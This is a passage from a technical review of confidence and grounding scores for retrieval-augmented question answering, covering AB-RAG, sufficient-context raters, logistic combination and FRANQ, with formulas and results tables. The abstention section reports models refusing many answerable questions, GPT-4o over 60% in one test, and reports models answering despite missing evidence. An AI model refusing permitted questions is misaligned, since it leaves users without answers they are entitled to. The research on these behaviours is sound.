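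Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by a confidence measure and a method of marking answers distorts AUROC systematically, rather than just adding noise. They also compared eight confidence measures under seven marking methods and found that the ranking of the measures changed with the marking method. Using an answer's length as its confidence score was competitive under methods based on word overlap, but came last when a language model judged correctness. The language model's judgments agreed better with those of human annotators.

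The same bias may make AB-RAG's confidence signal look better than it is. Longer answers can vary more in wording between samples, so if agreement depends on wording, Haiku's longer answers would get low confidence and also fail exact match. This could explain some of confidence's lead over the composite. Regrading the answers by meaning would show whether it does.

Similarity has also failed on longer answers. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones written by ChatGPT. A threshold set to catch about 95% of the wrong answers also flagged every correct one. When the wrong answers were taken from other questions, the same kind of detector caught 96% of them with no false alarms, so success on swapped answers is weak evidence that a detector works on realistic errors. When GPT-4o-mini judged the HaluEval answers,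 it caught 67% of the wrong ones and flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that similarity would flag about 78% of the correct answers if its threshold were set to catch the same share of wrong ones.

The relationship between evidence similarity and support can also reverse from one model to another. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) links each sentence of an answer to every passage with a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, and scores the answer by how well its sentences are connected to the evidence. Across 875 test answers from six older models, supported answers scored slightly higher on average than unsupported ones for the three Llama 2 models, but slightly lower for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got a perfect score because it closely followed the wording of the passages, even though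 it added something they did not contain.

Most of these differences are tiny. Only GPT-3.5 is far from chance, with an AUROC of 0.244, and that figure is based on roughly a dozen unsupported answers. Shen also reports that reversing the score for the GPT and Mistral models raises the pooled AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. But the AUROC within that group was 0.509, and reversing a score cannot improve a ranking already slightly better than chance. The gain must come from comparisons between these models and the others, which have different rates of unsupported answers, so it does not show that the reversed score finds errors within either group.

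### Which way retrieval spread points

AB-RAG first subtracted the variance of the reranker's scores, on the assumption that widely spread scores meant an unsure retriever. On Haiku's HotpotQA answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.427. Adding the variance instead gave 0.573, and AB-RAG concluded that the original sign was wrong.

The two numbers must add up to 1 because reversing a score reverses the order of every pair of answers, so the second number is not new evidence for the new sign. Both are within 0.09 of chance. On Qwen's answers to HotpotQA questions, the corrected signal scored 0.429, so the original sign would have done better. Of the four tests, only Haiku on TriviaQA, at 0.594, gives reasonable support for the correction.

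Retrieval researchers had already studied this signal as a way to predict search quality without human relevance judgements. *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023) explains that the most common score-based predictor, Normalised Query Commitment (NQC), uses the standard deviation of the retrieval scores. A wide spread goes with less unrelated material in the results, so it predicts a better search, which is consistent with AB-RAG's corrected sign.

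But AB-RAG takes its scores from a reranker, and the older rule doesn't hold for those scores. *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models that decide when to search. With a reranker, the correlation between NQC and answer quality was 0.05 for one model and 0.01 for the other. The top passage's score had a stronger correlation with answer quality, at 0.24 and 0.17. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) found that the sign of NQC's correlation depends on the ranker. When Llama-3-8B answered 3,610 search questions, the correlation was 0.12 if an embedding model ranked the passages and −0.13 if a reranker did. The top passage's score had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.23 in both cases.

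AB-RAG's rescaling also removes the difference that the signal was supposed to measure. If five passages have raw scores of 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, one stands out. If the scores are 2.1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the reranker barely distinguishes between them. After rescaling, both sets become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.16. The signal then depends only on the shape of the distribution, and it is most favourable when the passages fall into two groups of similar size.

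Rescaling also limits how much the variance can affect the composite. With five passages, the variance is always between 0.10 and 0.24 unless all the scores are identical. At a weight of 0.25, it adds between 0.025 and 0.06 to the composite, whereas going from two agreeing samples to three adds 0.23. A signal's influence depends on its range as well as its weight, and by that measure AB-RAG is almost entirely a confidence score.

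Setting weights by hand can be reasonable. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that weighted sums predict outcomes better than expert intuition even when the weights are not fitted to data, and that equal weights work well. But such a sum requires knowing whether a higher value of each predictor goes with a higher or lower outcome, and two of AB-RAG's three signals do not reliably meet this requirement. Fitting the weights can help with this. When Tian and colleagues learned them by regression, adding retrieval signals to the model's confidence improved predictions of answer quality.

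### What the threshold arithmetic rules out

Some of AB-RAG's published results are impossible under its published formula. For numbers between 0 and 1, the square of a number is never larger than the number itself, so if the mean is $m$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \overline{s^2} - m^2 \le m - m^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

$S_3$ therefore cannot exceed 0.25, and the composite cannot exceed 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.8125. The clip never has any effect.

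Yet the author reports a TriviaQA question on which the system scored 0.83 and stopped after one round. Another stayed at 0.22, although with three samples $S_1$ is at least 1/3 and contributes at least 0.23 to the score. The author also tried a threshold of 0.90, which no answer can reach, so every question should have used all three rounds. The reported averages were 1.27 rounds for Qwen, 2.61 for Haiku on HotpotQA and 2.88 for Haiku on TriviaQA. At least some of the results must come from different weights or an earlier version of the signals.

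The standard threshold of 0.6 causes a separate difficulty. With three samples, the formula leaves only these possibilities:

| Largest group of agreeing samples | Contribution of $S_1$ | Highest possible composite | Reaches 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.81 | Always |
| 2 of 3 | 0.47 | 0.58 | Never |
| 1 of 3 | 0.23 | 0.35 | Never |

An answer passes if all three samples agree and fails otherwise. For Llama and Haiku, no value of the similarity or retrieval signals can change a decision, so a system that ignored both and searched again whenever the samples disagreed would behave identically. The accuracy gains from extra searching are therefore evidence for using sample agreement as a stopping rule, not for the composite score.

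Together, the two grounding signals can add at most 0.11 to the score, less than the 0.23 between one level of agreement and the next. They can only reorder answers with the same level of agreement, so their effect on AUROC comes from breaking ties.

This makes it possible to check the AUROC reported for confidence alone. Under the published weights, every answer above the threshold has $S_1 = 1$. On HotpotQA, 181 of Haiku's final answers were above the threshold, and 66 of those were right. All 19 answers below it were wrong. Confidence alone would then rank each right answer above 19 of the 134 wrong ones and level with the other 115. That gives an AUROC of 0.57, but the study reports 0.769. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives 0.75, against a reported 0.776. The reported figures for confidence alone must therefore come from answers other than the final ones, or from different settings.

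The composite's shortfall therefore doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison. If the published weights did produce the final answers, the composite would be better than confidence alone on HotpotQA (0.682 against 0.57) and slightly worse on TriviaQA (0.733 against 0.75). The study offers no sound evidence that the composite beats confidence, but it doesn't establish that the composite is worse.

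### How often high-scoring answers were right

The author's central claim is that an answer with high confidence is usually right. These are the shares of answers that exact match counted as right on each side of the 0.6 threshold:

| Test | Right above the threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 34.7% of 199 | 0% of 1 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 51.6% of 155 | 22.2% of 45 |
| Haiku, HotpotQA | 36.5% of 181 | 0% of 19 |
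| Haiku, TriviaQA | 57.6% of 139 | 0% of 61 |

The threshold separated better answers from worse ones, most clearly for Haiku on TriviaQA. But in two of the four tests, most of the answers above it were wrong by this measure. The threshold was not useful for Qwen, because only one of its answers fell below it.

Under the published formula, every Haiku answer above the threshold scored at least 0.70. If the score is read as the probability that an answer is right, it is at least 33 points too high on HotpotQA and at least 12 points too high on TriviaQA. The author never claims that the score is a probability and does not report its expected calibration error, but anyone who saw a confidence of 0.75 beside an answer would probably read it as a 75% chance that the answer is right.

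Exact match exaggerates the gap because it rejects answers like "Wichita, Kansas". Haiku scores 50.7% on HotpotQA under a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, compared with 33.0% under exact match. For the confidence scores to match accuracy on HotpotQA, 61 of the 115 high-scoring answers marked wrong would have to be right in substance. On TriviaQA, 18 of 59 would be enough, which is more plausible. The zeros below the threshold are also uncertain, because exact match may have rejected some correct answers whose wording varied between samples.

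### A package that gives token confidence no weight

The Composite Grounding Score, a software package from a master's thesis project at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna, uses a similar sum with nearly opposite weights. It estimates the risk that an answer is not grounded in the retrieved text. The default weights in the project's own documentation, *cgs-rag* (Kumar, 2026), are 0 for token confidence, 0.15 for an NLI model's estimate of entailment, and 0.85 for the cosine similarity between answer and text.

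In the documentation's example, the question is about the capital of France and the answer is about Berlin. The entailment estimate is 0 and the similarity is 0.303, which gives a risk of 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.697 = 0.742. This is above the default threshold of 0.40, so the package flags the answer.

Kumar reports that adding token confidence raised AUROC by only 0.0036 on 500 HaluEval examples. This doesn't contradict AB-RAG, where confidence was the strongest signal, because the package reads token probabilities from Llama 3.2, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval. The signal therefore measures the probability that one model assigns to another model's text, rather than a model's confidence in its own answer.

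The sign of the similarity signal again depends on the data. On HaluEval, where the wrong answers borrow words from the source text, high similarity indicates risk. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in ordinary RAG systems, the documentation treats high similarity as evidence of grounding. One passage in the documentation says the package's defaults follow HaluEval, but the listed settings have the opposite sign. Similarity carries 85% of the weight, so a user who gets the direction wrong would mostly flag the better answers.

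To avoid this, the package has a calibration step that chooses the direction, weights and threshold from 50 to 100 labelled examples. That is a small sample, given that 200 questions were too few to settle the sign of AB-RAG's retrieval signal on HotpotQA. The step looks for the weights with the highest AUROC and the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall. Neither criterion compares the scores with observed error rates, so the step is not calibration in the statistical sense.

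The package also does poorly on short answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for wrong answers of up to four words that reuse the source's wording. AB-RAG suggests replacing similarity with an entailment check for such answers, but Kumar gives an example where the NLI model assigned only 0.31 to the correct answer "Paris", given a paragraph about Paris. A single word isn't a claim that a passage could entail, so an entailment check would probably work better on a full statement built from the question and the answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris".

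## Self-rated confidence with a check for sufficient context

Joren and colleagues checked directly whether the retrieved passages can answer the question, whereas AB-RAG measures similarity. They also learned the weights from data. Their study first appeared in November 2024, and its models (mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B) are now old. Later researchers have retested most parts of the method on newer models.

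### Judging whether the passages are enough

Context is sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, whereas an entailment check tests one known answer. The two checks can disagree when the known answer is wrong or concerns a different person with the same name. When an answer depends on several connected facts, sufficient context must include all of them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, but it would be enough if the text also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

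Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the 93% accuracy reported earlier with one worked example in its prompt, and 87% without it. For the composite score, Joren and colleagues used a cheaper rater, FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to grade text, which classified 88% of the same 115 cases correctly. FLAMe's precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted 10 of the 53 insufficient contexts, while Gemini accepted 4. The composite score therefore relied on a more lenient check than the one that reached 93%.

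FLAMe can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers split each context into 1,600-token chunks and called the whole context sufficient if any chunk was. As with AlignScore, this can miss an answer that depends on two chunks together. It also gives the rater more chances to wrongly accept a context. With four chunks and an independent 5% chance of a false acceptance on each, the chance for the whole context would be 19%. The FLAMe prompt in the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of sufficient and insufficient documents. Given the rater's accuracy, this is probably a misprint, or else the model relied on the label names instead of the definitions.

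Judging whether context is sufficient is still hard for a newer model. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, ran the published rater prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They used matched pairs of cases, one with sufficient context and one without. Some pairs were built by swapping a needed passage for a related one. They measured how often the rater ranked the sufficient case higher, counting ties as half. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the average of the rater's accuracy on sufficient cases and its accuracy on insufficient ones. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the 2024 cases works out at 0.93. The newer test is probably harder, since many of its insufficient cases lack just one fact. Luna gave both cases the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

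Chen and colleagues' own scorer, RINSE, gives a graded score instead of a label and reached 0.837. It adds up three measures: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model's internal state resembles its state when given sufficient evidence. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained a classifier on the answering model's internal activations instead of using a separate rater. The classifier distinguishes sufficient, insufficient and conflicting evidence, and it reached up to 91% accuracy across 16 open models. The test used invented facts and one style of document set. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not usually provide.

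### Do models notice the gap themselves?

A separate check for sufficient context is useful because models don't reliably decline to answer when the retrieved passages fall short. In 2024, three models declined less often with retrieval than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The Gemini figures come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so refusing to answer from memory is sensible there. Retrieval is also meant to reduce refusals, provided that correct answers replace them.

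The rate of wrong answers is a better measure of harm. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of Joren's co-authors, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Even this comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those where the retrieved context was insufficient, which are likely to be harder.

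The prompt may also explain part of the result. It told the models to use only the search results but did not mention declining. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. The model made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. An extra sentence telling it to answer only from the material and point out any gap reduced this rate to zero, and reduced the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%. The pilot has only 30 cases, and Haiku judged its own answers, but with a stronger judge, the final rates were still low, at 2% and 9%.

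Such instructions work less well when the gap is harder to see. Chen and colleagues told 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some also refused more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models, including Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1. When a crucial fact was missing, the models answered anyway 11.5% of the time on average with a single passage and 57% with several documents. With single passages, GPT-4o made the opposite error, refusing over 60% of the answerable questions.

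The 2024 finding that context reduces abstention does not hold in general. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a single search raised the rate of correct abstention for most configurations tested, although repeated searching lowered it again. After a single search, Gemini 3 Flash attempted 95.1% of the answerable questions and correctly abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable ones. Newer models do better, but they still attempt some unanswerable questions that a sufficiency check could catch.

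A check for sufficient context does not detect false passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the context lacked the information. With no supporting passage, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The edited context still counts as sufficient, so even a perfect sufficiency rater would raise the score of the wrong answer.

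### Why sufficiency alone is a poor rule

The simplest policy would be to withhold every answer whose context is insufficient. This table gives the percentage of questions that each 2024 model answered correctly with sufficient and with insufficient context. Musique questions require two to four linked facts.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
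| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues think the answers mostly came from the models' training. Some questions, such as yes-or-no questions, also allow a lucky guess. In other cases the passages supply part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. For example, one question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages mention the game and name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

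On Musique, the rater marked 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. For every 100 questions, a rule that kept only answers with sufficient context would keep about 37 of GPT-4o's correct answers and discard 34. Accuracy among the answers kept would be 83%, up from 71% without the rule. The loss of correct answers would be much smaller on the 115 hard cases that people had labelled, where the models were right only 8% to 23% of the time when the context was insufficient.

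Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used RINSE alone to decide whether to call each of their 12 models. The models answered fewer of the cases with insufficient context (51.1%, down from 63.6%), but also fewer of those with sufficient context (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

Joren and colleagues also tried to train a model to abstain. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers, always where the context was insufficient. But the model's abstention rate on Musique fell from 11.8% to 2.2%.

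### Two measures of confidence

The composite also uses the model's confidence in its answer, so it keeps some answers that lack sufficient context. For Gemma, Joren and colleagues measured confidence with P(True). They sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge 5 times whether an answer was correct. The confidence score is the resulting probability of "correct". If every sampled answer gets 5 checks, one question takes 120 model calls.

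That was too expensive for the commercial models, so Gemini and GPT-4o got a cheaper measure, P(Correct). In response to a single prompt, the model gives its most likely and second most likely answers, each with a probability, and the system keeps the answer with the higher probability. Differences between Gemma's and Gemini's results may therefore come from the confidence measure as well as the model.

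The benefit of either measure depends on the model. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) kept only the 30% of answers in which each model was most confident. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 92.4% to 96.8% for GPT-5.4. It barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell from 85.3% to 55.1% for DeepSeek-R1. A composite with a fixed positive weight on confidence would make DeepSeek-R1 worse, which is a good reason to fit the weight.

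### Joining them with logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. Let $c$ be the confidence and let $s$ be 1 if the rater finds the context sufficient and 0 if not. Then

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

Fitting finds the three weights that make the known outcomes in a labelled training set most probable. Joren and colleagues predicted the probability that an answer is wrong instead of right, which only reverses the signs of the weights. The system abstains when the estimated chance of a right answer falls below a chosen threshold.

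The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the weights are $\beta_0 = -2$, $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1$.

| Answer | Confidence | Context sufficient? | Weighted sum | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.6 | yes | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.9 | no | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.6 | no | −0.2 | 0.45 |

Confidence alone would rank C above B and would not distinguish A from C. The composite score ranks B slightly above C, but C still passes a threshold of 0.5. A strict sufficiency rule would have withheld C.

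Because $s$ takes only two values, the method amounts to two thresholds on confidence. An estimated chance of 0.5 corresponds to a weighted sum of zero, so here an answer needs a confidence of at least 0.33 with sufficient context and 0.67 without it. The thresholds always differ by $\beta_2/\beta_1$. If $\beta_2$ is zero, they are equal and the composite ranks answers exactly as confidence does.

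Mohammadi points out that the two-valued label treats partial coverage as insufficient, so passages that cover two parts of a three-part question receive the same penalty as passages that cover none. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded rater as future work, and a score like RINSE could replace $s$.

The quality of fitted weights also depends on the training data. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares a logistic confidence model with the hand-weighted rule it replaced, on 37 answers from a data-analysis system. The fitted model ranked the answers worse and had an ECE of 0.337, against 0.189 for the rule. Its training set held only answerable questions, so it did not learn to assign low confidence to answers when the question needed clarification first. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a logistic combination of seven uncertainty signals did worse than chance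 on biomedical datasets with few errors. Joren and colleagues appear to have fitted separate weights for each model and dataset, which avoids the problem of transfer but doesn't show how well the method would work on a new kind of question.

### Gains over confidence alone

The combined score matched or beat confidence alone in Joren and colleagues' tests, with the clearest gains on HotpotQA. For Gemma 27B, accuracy on the answered questions rose by over 10% where accuracy was highest and the system answered few questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose by over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The Gemini result is more reliable because it rests on more answers. With 500 questions in the sample, answering 10% of them leaves at most 50 answers, so a gain of ten percentage points there means at most five more correct answers.

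For Gemma on Musique, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero, so the two curves were identical and there was no gain. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy of 18.4%. They argue that when most answers are wrong, confidence already predicts most of the errors and the label adds no information.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation. By the figures in the table above, sufficient context multiplied Gemma's odds of being right by 2.7 on Musique and 2.9 on HotpotQA, so the label was about equally informative on both. But those figures use Gemini's labels, and the regression used FLAMe's, which may have been worse on Musique. Musique supplies 20 snippets for each question and spreads the needed facts among them, so cutting the text into chunks could easily separate those facts. HotpotQA contexts had only five passages. Rerunning the regression with Gemini's labels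 would test this explanation.

Joren and colleagues measured only the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and reported neither ECE nor a Brier score for the composite. Their curves depend only on how the score ranks answers, so the study does not show that the probabilities from the logistic regression are well calibrated.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured how well agreement among 16 samples matched accuracy in models of about 7 billion parameters. On English questions, the Brier score was 0.127 with no passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 when one of the ten supported the answer. Part of the improvement probably comes from the questions becoming easy, but the same level of confidence also seems less trustworthy when support is missing. The regression cannot represent this because it shifts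 the score by a fixed amount when context is insufficient and gives confidence the same weight $\beta_1$ either way. Adding a term for the product $c \times s$ would let that weight depend on whether the context is sufficient.

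## Different confidence measures for supported and unsupported claims

FRANQ (Faithfulness-based Retrieval Augmented Uncertainty Quantification) lets the effect of confidence depend on whether the passages support the claim, which Joren and colleagues' regression does not. Fadeeva and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, in the paper with the chestnut example. It estimates whether a claim is true, using faithfulness only as a step towards that estimate. A faithful claim can be false only if its source is false, whereas an unfaithful claim usually comes from the model's own memory, so its accuracy depends on how good that memory is. FRANQ therefore uses one confidence measure for supported claims and another for unsupported ones, and weights the two by the estimated support.

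### The formula

Let $F$ mean that the retrieved passages entail a claim, and $T$ that the claim is true. A true claim is either faithful or unfaithful, so the chance of truth is the sum of two cases:

$$P(T) = P(T \text{ and } F) + P(T \text{ and not } F)$$

The chance of two things together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Applying this to both terms gives the law of total probability, which is FRANQ's formula:

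$$P(T) = P(F)\,P(T \mid F) + \bigl(1 - P(F)\bigr)\,P(T \mid \text{not } F)$$

Suppose a claim has a support of 0.9, and its chance of being true is 0.6 if it is faithful and 0.2 if it is not. The score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56, compared with 0.9 from support alone.

If $s$ is the support and $q_F$ and $q_U$ are the chances of truth in the faithful and unfaithful cases, the formula becomes

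$$P(T) = q_U + s\,(q_F - q_U)$$

Support therefore affects the score only to the extent that $q_F$ and $q_U$ differ. If the model has learned a fact well, so that $q_U$ is 0.9 and $q_F$ is 0.95, a drop in support from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the score only from 0.945 to 0.905. If $q_U$ is 0.2 instead, the same drop lowers it from 0.875 to 0.275. Correct answers from memory can thus keep high scores even with little support.

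The law of total probability is exact for true probabilities, but FRANQ has only estimates. FRANQ also assumes that AlignScore captures everything relevant to whether a claim is faithful, and that a single confidence measure captures everything relevant to whether the claim is true, with one measure for faithful claims and another for unfaithful ones.

### How FRANQ estimates each part

AlignScore, the entailment-style model described earlier, supplies $s$. It predicted the faithfulness labels on long answers from Llama 3B with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.642 for the best other signal. More than 40% of the claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so reducing the scores to yes or no would discard a good deal of information. For short answers, FRANQ puts the question in front of the answer before comparing them with a passage. This partly avoids having to judge whether a passage entails a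 single word, such as "Paris".

For unsupported claims in long answers, the confidence measure is the claim's probability without the passages. The system feeds the finished answer back through the model with the question but no retrieved text, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens $S(c)$ that express the claim $c$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{t \in S(c)} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $y_t$. The model could see the passages when it wrote that earlier text, so some of their influence remains. The product is also not adjusted for length, so a twelve-token claim in which each token has a probability of 0.8 scores only 0.07, which is far too low to be the probability that the claim is true.

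Fadeeva and colleagues give two descriptions of the measure for supported claims in long answers. One is MaxNLI, which uses an NLI model's probabilities that a passage entails or contradicts the claim. It divides the entailment probability by the sum of the two and keeps the highest result over all passages. It ignores the probability that the passage is neutral, so a passage with 2% entailment, 1% contradiction and 97% neutral scores 0.67. The examples in the appendix instead use the claim's probability when the passages are in the prompt. The results reported with the two descriptions are identical for Llama 3B and Falcon 3B, so one description probably does not match what they ran. The choice makes little difference, because long-answer results hardly depended on this measure when they tested alternatives.

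For short answers, both confidence measures compare repeated samples. Semantic entropy is the measure for supported answers. For unsupported ones, FRANQ uses the sum of eigenvalues, which Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed in *Generating with confidence* (2024). It treats the sampled answers as points in a network, with the similarity in meaning between two answers as the strength of their link. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix that describes this network, its normalised Laplacian, give

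$$U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

$U$ works as a graded count of distinct meanings. If five samples all mean the same, $U$ is 1. If they form two groups with nothing in common, $U$ is 2, and if all five differ, it is 5. Two samples with a similarity of 0.5 give 1.33, whereas semantic entropy requires assigning them to either one cluster or two. The graded count should help with pairs like "1998" and "1 October 1998".

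The researchers chose these measures by their performance on Llama 3B. Among answers with an AlignScore above 0.5, semantic entropy had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.510, and the sum of eigenvalues had 0.476. Below 0.5, the sum of eigenvalues scored higher, with 0.560 compared with 0.502 for semantic entropy. Both measure agreement, so AlignScore is the only direct measure of grounding in the short-answer version.

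### Isotonic regression and separate fits

Semantic entropy and the sum of eigenvalues are on different scales, and neither is a probability. FRANQ uses isotonic regression to convert each measure into a probability that the claim is true. The regression finds the mapping with the smallest squared error on labelled examples, subject only to the rule that a higher confidence score can never map to a lower probability.

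One way to fit the mapping is to sort the examples from lowest to highest score, give each true claim a value of 1 and each false claim a value of 0, and average neighbouring values wherever they fall. In this invented example, the third claim is true and the fourth is false, so both get 0.5.

| Raw score | True? | Fitted chance of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 0 |
| 0.2 | no | 0 |
| 0.4 | yes | 0.5 |
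| 0.5 | no | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | yes | 1 |

Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores, so it changes the ranking of a single signal very little. It can change FRANQ's ranking because the formula combines two measures, and the regression determines which value of one is equivalent to a given value of the other.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the confidence measures. The simpler one fits each measure to all the training claims. The full method, condition-specific calibration, fits the measure for supported claims only to faithful training claims and the measure for unsupported claims only to unfaithful ones.

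Suppose 100 training answers have the same raw confidence. Of these, 60 are supported and 54 of them are right, while 40 are unsupported and 12 of them are right. A single fit gives all 100 answers a value of 0.66. Separate fits give the supported answers 0.90 and the unsupported answers 0.30. With separate fits, a new answer with the same raw confidence scores 0.84 if its support is 0.9 and 0.36 if its support is 0.1. With a single fit, it scores 0.66 in both cases, because $q_F$ and $q_U$ are equal and support drops out of the formula.

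FRANQ uses different confidence measures for supported and unsupported claims, so support still has some effect on the combined score. But the law of total probability requires the chance that a claim is true within each group, and a single fit averages over both groups. Estimating the chance for each group requires separate fits.

By the same reasoning, calibrating AlignScore against the faithfulness labels should improve FRANQ. But when the researchers tried this on Llama 3B's long answers, the rejection ratio fell from 0.223 to 0.112. They suggest that calibration may have discarded fine distinctions between claims. Whatever the cause, FRANQ's performance does not follow directly from its derivation.

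### The questions and their labels

The short-answer tests used four public question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and SimpleQA. Each supplied 200 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. A retriever fetched five passages per question from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, and a GPT-4 model compared each answer with the reference answer. The researchers left out questions that a model did not attempt.

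The long-answer dataset was built for the study from 76 questions. Of these, 44 came from an existing collection and were chosen because Llama 3B had made at least two false claims when answering them. GPT-4 wrote the other 32, which were technical questions, such as how solar power generates electricity. GPT-4o split the answers into single claims and matched each claim to the words that expressed it, which produced 1,782 claims for Llama 3B and 1,548 for Falcon 3B. The number of training claims is 500 in the paper's main text but 600 in its dataset statistics.

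A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled every claim for faithfulness and truth. A manual check found that its "false" and "unverifiable" verdicts were much less reliable than its "true" verdicts. Six student volunteers then rechecked every claim labelled "false" or "unverifiable", 359 for Llama 3B and 240 for Falcon 3B. They did not recheck the rest, so any false claim that GPT-4o had labelled "true" kept that label.

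The labels are noisy compared with the errors FRANQ has to find, because annotators disagreed about whether claims were true more than twice as often as claims were false. The Llama 3B test set probably contains only about 70 false claims, so a few changed labels could noticeably alter the results.

FRANQ needs few labelled examples. Its results levelled off at about 120 training questions for short answers and peaked at about 300 claims for long ones. Fitting takes less than a second, but computing the signals takes longer. Fadeeva and colleagues report that FRANQ adds 1.7 seconds to an answer that takes 2.2 seconds. Their component timings are for the long-answer version, so the 1.7 seconds may not include the extra samples that short answers need.

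### Short answers

These are the prediction rejection ratios on short answers, averaged over the four question sets. XGBoost, a standard method built from many small decision trees, is an alternative way to combine the signals.

| Score | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANQ, separate fits | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.540 | 0.283 |
| FRANQ, single fits | 0.537 | 0.411 | 0.534 | 0.258 |
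| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.403 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Semantic entropy alone | 0.525 | 0.278 | 0.519 | 0.261 |
| Sum of eigenvalues alone | 0.518 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.260 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.207 | 0.372 | 0.224 | 0.158 |
| XGBoost, FRANQ's three signals | 0.409 | 0.368 | 0.385 | 0.196 |
| XGBoost, all signals | 0.494 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.301 |

Without calibration, the composite performs worse than one of its three signals alone on every model. On Llama 3B, the composite scores 0.403, while semantic entropy alone scores 0.525.

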